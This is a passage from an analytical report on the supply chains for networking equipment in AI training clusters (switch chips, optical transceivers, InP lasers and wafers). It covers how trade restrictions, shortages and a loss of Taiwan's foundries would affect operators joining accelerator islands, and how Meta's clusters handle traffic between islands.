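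Switches use very little of TSMC's output. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Joining 32 islands of 2,048 accelerators without blocking takes 2,048 more switches, whose chips would fit on about 35 wafers, or 70 if half the chips were faulty. The 65,536 accelerators would take about 1,100 wafers at one large chip each, if none were faulty. After a cutoff, cluster owners cannot buy switches because the factory has stopped or a government forbids the sale. A shortage of wafers would matter much less.

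### Modules, lasers, wafers and indium

Chinese companies do most of the final assembly of optical modules. Vallo reports that the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink ranked first and second by revenue from data-centre optics in 2025, followed by the American company Coherent. Innolight has 27 per cent of the market for data-centre transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*.

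Chinese makers together have 56 per cent of manufacturing capacity in 2026, according to Martindale (2026) in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, and 66 per cent of supply to the global market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Both figures could be correct. If Chinese factories run closer to full capacity than their rivals, their share of sales will be higher than their share of capacity. The two figures may also cover different kinds of module.

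The capacity figure is more useful to a buyer who loses access to Chinese modules, because it shows how much the other makers could supply at full output. They have about 44 per cent of world capacity, and buyers in other countries would want much of it. Neither figure gives the Chinese share of modules in American data centres.

The laser is the scarcest part of the module. Fast single-mode modules use two main types. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one chip, and the modulator switches the light to encode the data. A continuous-wave (CW) laser only emits steady light, and a separate silicon chip modulates it.

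The market research firm TrendForce expects Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric to hold 55 per cent of combined EML and CW laser capacity in 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*. Each type on its own is more concentrated. Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric have about 72 per cent of the EML market. Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, LandMark and LuxNet have about 74 per cent of CW capacity.

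TrendForce puts total capacity at 50.7 million lasers a month, or about 600 million a year. Vallo expects the industry to ship about 150 million transceivers of 800 Gbps or more in 2026 and 2027. If that is the total for both years, the average is 75 million a year. If each were an 800 Gbps module with eight lanes and one laser per lane, they would use 600 million lasers a year, the industry's entire capacity. Many modules need fewer lasers, so there is some spare capacity, but probably not much.

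Joining the 32 islands would require the 65,536 missing twin-port modules. At eight lasers each, they contain about 524,000 lasers, or 1 per cent of one month's capacity.

Laser makers do not depend on TSMC in the way that switch designers do. Broadcom makes its indium phosphide (InP) lasers in its own factories and, according to its *Form 10-K*, does most of its manufacturing with such materials in the United States and Singapore. But laser makers rely on a few suppliers for the InP wafers, or substrates, on which they grow the layers of each laser. Sumitomo, a Japanese company, and AXT, an American one, supply almost 80 per cent of these substrates, and JX, also Japanese, supplies about 10 per cent, according to Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. Uko reports that AXT makes most of its substrates in China and needs Chinese licences to export them.

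China has controlled exports of InP since February 2025, which has delayed licences and pushed up prices, according to *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026). American laser makers have nevertheless tied themselves more closely to AXT. Coherent agreed to prepay it $22.3 million for three years of committed 6-inch wafer capacity (Wang, 2026, *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*). Lumentum will pay deposits of $87 million for capacity until the end of 2031 (Shanghai Metals Market, *Lumentum Commits $87 Million to Secure AXT’s InP Wafer Capacity Through 2031*). These contracts reserve capacity at AXT's factories, but the shipments still need Chinese export licences.

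At the bottom of the supply chain, China refines about 70 per cent of the world's indium, according to TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck*. Refiners recover indium mainly as a by-product of zinc, so a higher price does little to raise output quickly. But indium is probably not the tightest constraint on supply, because most of it goes into the transparent coatings on display screens, and laser makers could outbid screen makers for a small part of it.

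Vallo goes further and warns against the phrase "InP shortage". He says raw wafers matter less than factories that can turn them into lasers reliable enough for large data centres, at a high yield and with 200 Gbps per lane. Other Yole analysts expect device-grade InP wafers to determine the rate of growth, according to Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*. The two views are consistent if "device-grade" means wafers good enough for such lasers. Either way, a new supplier would need years of work on crystal growth and testing, so an emergency purchase of indium would not produce lasers soon after a cutoff.

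| Part | Main suppliers | Who makes it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco, Marvell; Huawei in China | Mostly TSMC, at 3 to 7 nm; SMIC, a Chinese foundry, for Huawei |
| Network-card chips | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Probably mostly TSMC; 7 nm for the usual H100 card |
| DSPs | Marvell, Broadcom, Cisco | Foundries with advanced nodes, probably mostly TSMC |
| Finished modules | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Chinese companies have 56% of capacity |
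| InP lasers | Broadcom, Lumentum, Sumitomo Electric, Mitsubishi Electric | Largely the suppliers' own factories; Broadcom's are mostly in the US and Singapore |
| InP wafers | Sumitomo, AXT, JX | Japanese companies, and AXT's factories in China |
| Refined indium | Chinese refiners | China, about 70% |

Modules also contain lenses, filters, isolators and fibre connectors. Quinn reports Innolight's estimate that these passive optics make up 10 to 20 per cent of a module's material cost. Vallo calls them the underrated constraint, because faster modules need tighter tolerances.

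### What four kinds of cutoff would stop

The next table considers four events separately and assumes that each is complete. The column on Chinese export limits applies to a buyer outside China, and the column on an American import ban applies to a buyer in the United States. The last column applies to a buyer in China, the main target of American export controls on chips.

| Part | Taiwan's foundries stop | China stops exporting InP and modules | The US bars Chinese modules | The US bars exports to the buyer |
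|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Nearly all stop | Continue | Continue | American designs stop; Chinese ones continue |
| Switch chips | Nearly all stop | Continue | Continue | American designs stop; Huawei's continue |
| Network cards | Nearly all stop | Continue | Continue | Depends on the scope of the rule |
| DSPs | Nearly all stop | Continue | Continue | Depends on the scope of the rule |
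| Finished modules | Continue until DSPs run out | Chinese modules stop | New Chinese models stop; older models may continue | Chinese makers continue while they have DSPs |
| InP lasers | Mostly continue | Continue until wafers run short, then fall | Continue | Chinese lasers continue |
| InP wafers | Continue | AXT's Chinese output stops; Sumitomo and JX continue | Continue unless China retaliates | Chinese wafers continue |
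| Stock that might bridge the gap | Weeks to a few months of chips and modules | Weeks to a few months of wafers and modules | Little needed while older models remain on sale | Whatever the buyer stored in advance |

The entries on stock are guesses. TrendForce reports that inventories are shrinking along the whole InP chain and that customers are ordering earlier and paying large deposits, so suppliers probably hold few unsold parts. Broadcom keeps most of its finished products in a warehouse in Malaysia, where they would survive the loss of Taiwan's factories, but it would presumably ship them to its largest customers first.

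A few weeks of stock could still be plenty for a single owner. Vallo puts 2025 shipments of data-centre modules that run at 400 Gbps or faster at over 55 million. One month's shipments would be about 4.6 million modules, enough for 70 projects the size of the worked example, although many would be the wrong type. The owner would have trouble getting ahead of larger buyers after the loss of Taiwan, or finding anyone willing to sell under export controls.

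The American import ban is the mildest of the four events. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications equipment, was drafting it in 2026. According to Business Standard, the draft covers only new models and would exempt many suppliers outside China. An American owner joining old clusters mostly wants older models, which match the ports on its switches. A wider ban would do more harm. Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors, according to a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited by Business Standard.

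The import ban and the Chinese export limits could easily come together, because China might answer a ban by refusing export licences for InP. American module makers would then have to replace the Chinese modules while losing some of the wafers for their own lasers. This would hurt China too, since Innolight earns 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, according to the same think-tank report, and Chinese module makers need American DSPs.

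Chinese limits would do the most damage to longer links, which the owner is most likely to lack. The usual multimode modules use lasers made of gallium arsenide (GaAs) instead of InP. Yole analysts cited by Compound Semiconductor say GaAs lasers work at 850 nm and cannot serve AI links beyond 100 metres. InP lasers serve the longer links because they work at 1,310 and 1,550 nm, where fibre loses less light. An owner could therefore build most of its network without InP in a compact hall, but not across separate buildings.

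### Whether networking is a second bottleneck

A shortage of new accelerators does not affect the surplus ones an owner already has, but a shortage of networking equipment leaves them in their old groups. The claim that networking is a second bottleneck, beyond the supply of accelerators, is therefore strongest when either supply can run short without the other.

If Taiwan's foundries stopped, switch chips, network cards and DSPs would disappear from the market at the same time as new accelerators, and no owner could expand by buying either. The world's total computing capacity would grow only through Chinese production and the output of the few advanced factories elsewhere. Owners would have a stronger reason to rearrange their existing accelerators, but fewer parts to do it with.

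If China limited supplies of InP or modules, TSMC would keep making accelerators, but their buyers might have no optics to connect them. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, made this argument against the American import ban, warning that chips without transceivers "literally could just sit there", according to Tom's Hardware. He was lobbying, and he probably overstated the effect of the draft ban, which spares older models. His warning would fairly describe a complete halt in Chinese supplies, at least for clusters too large for copper and multimode optics.

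American export controls block both kinds of chip at once, but a Chinese buyer would still have a working domestic optics industry. TrendForce describes a fairly complete Chinese InP supply chain. Yunnan Germanium makes 6-inch InP wafers, Yuanjie Semiconductor sells 100 Gbps EMLs, and Innolight is speeding up its tests of Chinese-made wafers. The buyer would probably lack switch chips and DSPs. An American owner facing Chinese export limits would have plenty of chips but too few lasers and modules.

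Production of networking equipment might recover from the loss of Taiwan sooner than production of accelerators. One 64-port switch serves about 13 accelerators in a three-tier network, so a small factory could supply many clusters. Packaging may also be easier to replace. According to CNAS, nearly every major AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on one base. The Next Platform describes Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch chip as a single piece of silicon, which probably makes it easier to package elsewhere. Broadcom already uses several outside packaging companies, including Amkor and Foxconn.

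The surviving factories would still need time to make up for the lost output. TSMC's first factory in Arizona makes 4 nm chips, but Stratechery's essay *TSMC Risk* notes that the chips return to Taiwan for packaging and testing. It adds that moving a design to another foundry, such as Samsung or Intel, takes years. CNAS estimates that building a new advanced factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. If governments decided which chips came first, giving priority to switches would use few wafers. Otherwise, accelerator and phone makers would probably outbid everyone else for the remaining capacity.

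There may be no published estimate of a Taiwan shock that counts networking parts separately. CNAS notes that networking chips come from the same kind of wafers as accelerators, but it studies a shortage caused by demand, not the loss of Taiwan. Stratechery discusses the danger from Chinese missiles but concentrates on TSMC's reluctance to build more factories. The recovery times above are therefore untested inferences from how the industry makes chips.

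### Substitute parts

An owner without access to the usual parts could use older switches, simpler modules, different optics or Chinese chips. Each removes one dependency but leaves others.

**Older switches.** A switch chip with half the capacity has half as many ports at the same speed. According to The Next Platform, replacing one newer chip port for port takes six of these, four as leaves and two as spines. The increase is smaller across a whole network. In the publication's example, 131,072 accelerators are connected at 200 Gbps each, using either two tiers of Tomahawk 6 switches or three tiers of 51.2 Tbps switches. The older design needs 3.3 times as many switches, which matches the formulas for fat trees (2,560 against 768). If the older switches don't require an extra tier, the number only doubles. An extra tier also requires more optics.

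These switches help an owner who can find used ones. After the loss of Taiwan, an owner could not rely on buying new ones, because TSMC also made the Tomahawk 4.

Linear pluggable optics (LPO) leave out the DSP, which saves one advanced chip per module. They use simpler amplifiers and laser drivers, and the switch chip does most of the signal cleaning. Vallo considers LPO suitable for short, tightly controlled links, and expects DSPs to remain essential for longer links and for networks of mixed equipment. An owner joining clusters of different ages would have both. Old switches may also lack signalling circuits strong enough to work without a DSP in the module. So LPO could supply some new links inside one hall of similar machines, but would probably fail for most links between old clusters.

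**Silicon photonics** puts the modulators and light detectors on a silicon chip, which ordinary chip factories can make in volume. It still needs an InP laser because, according to TrendForce, silicon can guide, modulate and split light but cannot generate it. When an electron in InP drops to a lower energy level, it can release the difference directly as light. In silicon the electron must also change its momentum, so it usually releases the energy as heat.

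This approach uses fewer lasers. Quinn explains that one laser can supply several lanes, so a module needs only a handful. The approach also shifts demand from EMLs to CW lasers, which come from a partly different group of companies. Vallo thinks this moves the pressure to CW lasers, chip testing and fibre alignment. An owner facing Chinese limits could get more modules from each InP wafer this way, but would still need the wafers.

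With co-packaged optics, the manufacturer builds the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip. According to Quinn, these switches draw light from fewer, more powerful lasers in a separate plug-in module, and repairs cost much more. The switch end of each link no longer needs a plug-in transceiver, which reduces the need for Chinese assembly. But an owner cannot add co-packaged optics to an old switch and has to buy a new one with a new chip, usually from TSMC, so this substitute increases the dependence on Taiwan. Yole expects co-packaged optics to have no material effect on shipments of ordinary modules over its three-year outlook, which suggests that few of these switches will reach the second-hand market soon.

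The Chinese company Huawei designs its own switch chips. The Next Platform wrote in 2025 that American restrictions confine Huawei to SMIC, whose best process at the time was 7 nm, and expected it to be the last of the major designers to match the Tomahawk 6. A cluster of older accelerators does not need a switch chip that fast. The Tomahawk 4, a 7 nm chip, has 25.6 Tbps of capacity, enough for the switch with 64 ports at 400 Gbps in the worked example for H100s. SMIC's process should therefore be good enough in principle to make the switch chips that such a network needs.

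SMIC's output could still be a limit, since Huawei's accelerators come from the same class of process. A 400 Gbps port also needs a DSP in its module, unless the link is short enough for copper or LPO. Once any stock of American DSPs ran out, Chinese designers would have to supply them too, and their ability to do so in volume is less certain than the supply of switches.

Passive copper cables contain no laser and no DSP, so none of the four events would stop their supply for long. They become impractical beyond a metre or two at 200 Gbps per lane, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. Slower lanes reach further, and the Tomahawk 5 can also drive active copper cables, which contain amplifying electronics, over four metres at 100 Gbps per lane. An owner with tightly packed racks could use copper between accelerators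 and leaf switches and save its scarce optical modules for the links above them.

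## What recent shortages and trade restrictions have shown

No owner of a large AI cluster is known to have lost all access to networking equipment, but buyers have faced several partial cutoffs. Since 2025, laser makers have been unable to fill their orders, China has required licences to export indium phosphide (InP), and the United States has considered a ban on new Chinese transceivers. The United States has also restricted the accelerators that its companies sell to China since 2022. Some parts remained available in every case, so these events are better evidence of how buyers cope with scarcity than with a total cutoff.

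### The laser shortage of 2025 and 2026

The American company Lumentum is the leading supplier of EMLs, the lasers with a built-in modulator that many fast modules use. Demand for its lasers exceeded its production capacity by roughly 30 per cent in 2025, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* reports that its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that Lumentum was still shipping over 30 per cent less than customers wanted. By October, Hurlston had told Bloomberg that the company was sold out until early 2029 and that some products would fall 30 per cent short through 2028, according to Asianet Newsable.

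The two ways of stating the gap differ slightly, because buyers get 77 per cent of what they want if demand is 30 per cent above supply, but 70 per cent if supply is 30 per cent below demand.

Supply grew rapidly throughout the shortage. The market research firm LightCounting estimates that sales of Ethernet transceivers rose by 93 per cent in 2024 and 82 per cent in 2025, to about three and a half times their 2023 level. TrendForce expects laser makers to double their combined monthly capacity for EMLs and continuous-wave (CW) lasers in 2026, according to LEDinside. RTTNews' *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News* (2026) reports that Lumentum's revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was 136 per cent higher than a year earlier.

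LightCounting also thinks that transceiver sales could have doubled again in 2025 if the InP chip makers had had more capacity, according to Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*. Sales actually grew 82 per cent. If LightCounting is right, the shortage left them about 9 per cent lower than they would have been, a much smaller shortfall than Lumentum's 30 per cent. This is probably partly because buyers who could not get EMLs used other lasers. Buyers also tend to order more than they need when they expect suppliers to fill only part of each order, which exaggerates unmet demand. Higher prices may also have made up for some of the revenue lost on units that were not sold.

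### Who got the lasers

Lumentum rationed its lasers mainly through contracts. By early 2026 it had committed all its EML capacity through 2027 to customers with long-term agreements, according to the call summary in Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It also raised prices, which increased its profit margins more than its revenue.

Nvidia reserved so much EML capacity early on that less was left for other buyers, according to a TrendForce analysis on LEDinside. In March 2026 it also invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its competitor Coherent, in deals that included purchase commitments and access to future capacity. Other buyers turned to CW lasers and silicon photonics, according to I-Connect007's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain*. CW lasers then became scarce too, partly because the equipment to make them has long delivery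 times.

Large buyers also reserved other parts. In Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*, a manager at a fibre supplier said that data-centre customers had taken all its capacity and "there's nothing we could provide for additional orders". A manager at a transceiver company with three production lines said that meeting one client's forecast up to 2028 would take about 20 more. Cloud companies responded by buying from five to seven optical suppliers instead of the usual two or three, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026), which summarises a LightCounting report.

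The owner of 32 islands from the worked example would be a small customer in this market. At the $2,000 per link that Feng and colleagues assume, its 65,536 missing links would cost about $131 million. Revenue from data-centre optical components reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Even at three times the normal price, the links would cost about 15 per cent as much as the accelerators they connect.

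The owner could afford to outbid almost anyone, but a supplier that has promised its whole output to other customers may have nothing to sell. The owner would probably have to buy finished modules from a company that already has an allocation. This could work in an ordinary shortage, but it would be much harder under export controls aimed at the owner, because companies with spare modules would break the law by selling to the owner.

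A shortage of fibre might also delay an owner who reuses old modules. Linking separate buildings takes new cable, and the supplier quoted by Nikkei Asia had none left for new orders. The research firm Dell'Oro reported that delivery times for the equipment that connects data centres to each other were also getting longer in early 2026 (Signal Integrity Journal, *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026*, 2026).

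The shortage depended on a steady supply of new accelerators to connect. If Taiwan's foundries stopped, few companies could build new clusters, and owners would need transceivers only for repairs and rewiring. Laser makers would soon have spare capacity, and the digital signal processors (DSPs) in the transceivers would become the scarce part instead.

A halt to Chinese exports of modules and InP would be more like the laser shortage, but worse. Accelerators would keep arriving while the supply of optics shrank. Transceiver makers were already meeting only about 77 per cent of demand in 2026, and Chinese companies supply 66 per cent of the world market. At current output, the remaining makers could therefore meet only about a quarter of today's demand. The share would be higher for buyers outside China, because Chinese buyers would no longer compete with them for those modules.

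### How long the shortage will last

In April 2026, LightCounting put demand for transceivers about 30 per cent above supply but expected the shortage to end by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware, laser makers are expanding capacity without waiting years for new factories by moving from 3-inch to 6-inch InP wafers. Coherent gets more than four times as many devices from a 6-inch wafer as from a 3-inch one, and each device costs less than half as much. It expected to double its capacity by the end of June 2026, a quarter ahead of plan, and to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

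By autumn, though, LightCounting's forecast looked too optimistic. IEEE ComSoc's August article still put the gap at roughly 30 per cent, although it may have repeated the April figure. In October Hurlston saw "no end in sight".

Hurlston has an interest in saying so, because Lumentum's value depends partly on the shortage lasting. Around the time of his July warning, Lumentum's shares had fallen 22 per cent in a month and AXT's 40 per cent, according to 莊's *光通訊成AI新瓶頸*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site. Lumentum's shares rose about 1.4 per cent overnight after his October remarks. In early November the chip designer Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion.

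Companies' payments are better evidence of a laser shortage than their public statements. Nvidia is unlikely to have invested $4 billion in two laser makers if it could buy all the lasers it wanted. Lumentum, one of the two, agreed to pay $87 million in deposits to reserve InP wafers. Its operating margin also rose from 1.3 to 28.5 per cent in a year, which is consistent with having more customers than it can serve. This evidence supports the claim that lasers were scarce in 2026, but it is much weaker support for a prediction about 2029.

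TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that the market for AI transceivers will grow from $16.5 billion in 2025 to $26 billion in 2026. LightCounting gives the same two figures, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. The two forecasts are probably not independent, since two firms would be unlikely to arrive at identical numbers separately.

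How quickly supply recovered from a cutoff would depend on whether the surviving laser makers could expand existing factories or needed new ones. Coherent and Lumentum added a lot of capacity within a few quarters by improving factories they already had. New factories take three to five years, according to Hurlston. Even Lumentum's fifth InP factory, a converted chip plant in North Carolina announced in March 2026, will not ramp up until around 2028.

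### China's licences for indium phosphide

China imposed export controls on indium phosphide and several other materials on 4 February 2025. AXT makes its indium phosphide wafers through a Chinese subsidiary, Tongmei, which could not resume exports until the Ministry of Commerce granted its first permits in June, according to *AXT Subsidiary Receives Export Permits for Indium Phosphide* (2025). Exports from one of the world's main sources stopped for about four months.

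AXT's revenue from InP gives a rough measure of the effect. These figures come from Semiconductor Today's reports on the company's results:

| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue | Chinese export controls |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $6.8 million | None on InP |
| January–March 2025 | $3.8 million | Begin in February |
| April–June 2025 | $3.6 million | First permits in June |
| July–September 2025 | $13.1 million | More permits, including for large orders |
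| October–December 2025 | $8.0 million | Fewer permits than expected |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 million | Licensing continues |

In the first half of 2025, AXT sold about $6.2 million less InP than it would have at the previous summer's rate. In the third quarter, it sold $6.3 million more than it would have at that rate. The controls therefore seem to have delayed sales more than they reduced them. But demand was rising fast, so AXT would probably have sold more over the year without the controls.

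The licences made deliveries slow and hard to predict. AXT said in 2025 that the ministry took about 60 business days to process a permit, and that customers were ordering earlier as a result. The company's fourth-quarter revenue was then $23 million, below its forecast of $27–30 million. The main reason was that the ministry issued fewer InP permits than AXT expected, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT's Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026).

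Laser production grew in 2025 despite the halt. Laser makers presumably used their stocks of wafers and bought from the Japanese suppliers, Sumitomo and JX, which the controls did not affect. This is encouraging for an owner facing a brief interruption, but a halt of a year or more would exhaust any stocks. Japanese suppliers would then have to replace all of AXT's output, when laser makers were already short of wafers.

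China can also use licences to favour some countries over others. North America's share of AXT's revenue fell from 6 per cent to 1 per cent in the year to early 2026, and Semiconductor Today attributes the fall to the permit restrictions. The figure covers all of AXT's products, including gallium arsenide, which also needs a licence. American laser makers may also take delivery of wafers in other countries, so the fall does not prove that China has cut them off.

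The controls had little effect on the price of indium metal. Tom's Hardware, citing the US Geological Survey, reports that exports of unwrought indium fell by 72 per cent between September 2024 and September 2025. The average American warehouse price rose only from about $340 per kilogram in 2024 to $390 in 2025. If laser makers had been very short of indium, the price would probably have risen much more.

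### The proposed American ban on Chinese transceivers

In August 2026, the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese optical transceivers, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FCC can already block foreign equipment through its Covered List. Manufacturers generally cannot import or market new models of listed products in the United States. The list used to name particular high-risk suppliers, but the FCC has extended it to whole categories of foreign-made technology, according to *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS.

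The FCC had apparently not added transceivers to its Covered List by late November 2026. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), dated 25 November, gives the new categories as drones and their components, routers, power inverters and advanced robotic devices. The proposal therefore offers no evidence yet of how a ban would affect clusters.

The existing categories suggest how a ban might work. Models the FCC authorised before the restriction remain legal, and a manufacturer can apply for an exemption, called a conditional approval. The applicant must describe its ownership and supply chain and present a detailed plan to move production to the United States. According to the law firm Steptoe, 71 companies have received approvals, and the average wait has fallen from 40 days to 24. A Japanese or Taiwanese module maker could plausibly qualify, but a Chinese one probably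 could not.

The Trump administration has also considered banning only Chinese modules that run at 3.2 terabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Manufacturers do not expect to make these in large numbers until 2028. Such a ban would not affect an owner connecting old clusters, because their switches cannot use modules that fast.

Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) have lobbied against the ban. Tom's Hardware argues that it would more than halve the supply available to American data centres, because most of the world's modules come from Chinese companies. This is probably too pessimistic, even if the ban covered every model, because American buyers would buy more from other makers while buyers elsewhere could take the Chinese modules. The United States would run short only by the amount its demand exceeded what non-Chinese factories could make. A Chinese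 export ban would leave much less room for such swaps, because no foreign buyer could get the Chinese modules.

### American export rules on connection speed

The first major American controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department issued in October 2022, required a licence to sell China a chip that exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, not counting its links to memory. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, including the H800, an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

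The restriction slowed the scale-up network inside each server but had little effect on the back-end network between servers. The H800's total NVLink bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second still allowed 1,600 gigabits per second in each direction, four times the speed of a 400 Gbps network card. Chinese companies could connect H800 servers with the same cards and switches used in H100 clusters, and they trained large models on these systems.

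In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer-rate threshold. The new limits, based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of chip area, also covered the H800. Connection speed returned as a criterion in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 (a weaker accelerator) or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government has changed the rules several times since then.

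The 2023 processing thresholds do not cover ordinary switch chips and network cards, which do very little of that kind of computing, but other rules can still block them. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence for many chips and computer components if they know the parts are for a Chinese supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s have that much computing power on paper, so a large AI cluster in a compact hall may well qualify. The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List and require a licence for nearly everything American that the company buys.

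A Chinese owner of surplus accelerators may find it easier to buy a network switch than another accelerator, as long as the owner is not on the Entity List and the cluster does not count as a supercomputer. To stop such owners from connecting their clusters, the American government would need to enforce its rules on networking parts as strictly as its rules on accelerators. Networking parts are cheaper and also go into ordinary data centres, so it would be harder to tell which buyers wanted them for AI.

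### Evidence of idle accelerators

The reports on the laser shortage describe rationing, deposits and rising prices, but none mentions an owner whose accelerators are idle for lack of switches or transceivers. Some owners should be in that position if networking is as serious a bottleneck as its suppliers claim.

ITI's warning about idle chips was a prediction about a ban it opposed. *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* (Li, 2026) similarly describes "stranded GPU capacity" as a future risk.

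The best-known report of idle accelerators came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. He blamed a lack of power and of finished buildings close to it, not a lack of networking equipment. An owner gathering scattered accelerators in one place could have the same problem.

The lack of documented cases is fairly weak evidence that networking is not a bottleneck. Companies have little reason to disclose that they have expensive hardware they cannot use. Large buyers also order networks and accelerators together, often from Nvidia, so a shortage of transceivers would be more likely to delay a whole cluster than to leave finished servers waiting for parts.

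The number of idle chips is also a poor measure of the problem a cutoff would create. An accelerator that isn't connected to other servers can still run trained models or train small ones, and an island of 2,048 accelerators can train a moderately large model. The owner of 32 such islands could keep every chip busy for years and still be unable to use them all in a single training run.

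## How large training clusters are connected in practice

Meta trained one of its best-known models on a network much like the 7:1 design for joining 32 islands. Papers from Meta, Google, OpenAI and a few other operators describe how much bandwidth large clusters have between islands and what training traffic the operators send over it.

### Meta's clusters, from 7:1 to 2.8:1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a cluster of about 24,000 H100s with 400 Gbps links. Each rack holds 16 GPUs and a leaf switch. A second tier of switches joins 192 racks into an island of 3,072 GPUs with full bandwidth between them, and a third tier joins eight islands in the same building with 7:1 oversubscription. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 of these GPUs, enough to require at least six islands.

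Each copy of that model occupied 128 GPUs, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism across 16 servers. An island had room for 24 copies, so Meta could keep each copy within a single island and send little except gradients over the oversubscribed top tier. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) explains that Meta's job scheduler uses each server's position in the network to divide a job so that as little traffic as possible crosses between islands. It lists all-reduce among the operations that tolerate oversubscription. All-to-all, which expert parallelism needs, requires full bandwidth.

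Two details of these clusters would help an owner rebuild them. Gangidi and colleagues report that Meta connects its leaf switches to the next tier with single-mode fibre and modules, which can also reach between buildings. According to *Meta's H100 clusters*, a summary of the published designs, the leaf switches have twice as much capacity to the next tier as to the GPUs, which reduces congestion. An owner could free one spine port per GPU by giving up that extra capacity, enough for each GPU to send at full speed out of its island. The owner would still need core switches to plug the links into.

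Meta increased the bandwidth between islands for its next generation of models, Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes a network that spans several nearby buildings, with three tiers of switches in each building and direct links between the top tiers. The oversubscription is 2.8:1 both between islands and between buildings, which leaves each GPU about 143 Gbps if all of them send at once. Meta lowered the ratio to support more kinds of parallelism at larger scale, probably so that it could send more than gradients between islands.

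*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports a test of this network with 98,304 H100s in four buildings. The test trained 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs within one building. After each step, GPUs with the same position in the 12 copies combined their gradients by passing data around a ring, with each GPU sending to one neighbour and receiving from another. The delay between GPUs in different buildings was 30 times as long as within a rack, but this exchange, called an all-reduce, moves so much data at once that the delay matters little.

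The paper doesn't say how long the exchange took, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If the model had 4 trillion parameters and each gradient took four bytes, each GPU held about 2 gigabytes of gradients and sent about 3.6 gigabytes around the ring. That takes 0.2 seconds at 143 Gbps and 0.5 seconds at 57 Gbps, the bandwidth under 7:1. On these assumptions, the exchange would have taken only 2.5 per cent of a training step of about 20 seconds, even on the older 7:1 network. Some of that time overlaps with computation, because Meta sends gradients while the GPUs are still computing.

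### The three-step all-reduce

Meta's ring connects whole copies of the model. Operators with several copies in each island can further reduce traffic between islands with the staged all-reduce, which runs within each island, then between islands, then within each island again.

Suppose a model with 1.8 trillion parameters is trained on the 32 islands of 2,048 accelerators each from the worked example. Its gradients fill 7.2 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

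After the first step, each accelerator holds its island's total for 1/2,048 of the gradients, or 3.5 gigabytes. In the second step, it exchanges that slice with its 31 counterparts in the other islands. In a ring of k islands, each accelerator sends 2(k−1)/k times the size of its slice, which is 6.8 gigabytes for 32 islands.

At 57 Gbps, the exchange between islands takes just under a second. If each copy instead ran on 256 accelerators and exchanged its gradients directly with copies in other islands, each accelerator would have to send 56 gigabytes over the thin links, which would take about eight seconds.

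The three steps suit a low-bandwidth link because the traffic leaving an island does not depend on how many accelerators or copies are in it. Each island sends slightly less than twice the size of the gradients per training step, or about 14 terabytes in this example. The more accelerators share that load, the less bandwidth each one needs. With ten islands of 40,000 accelerators, each one sends only 0.3 gigabytes. At 5 Gbps per accelerator, the minimum storage bandwidth that Nvidia specifies for its B300 servers, this takes about half a second.

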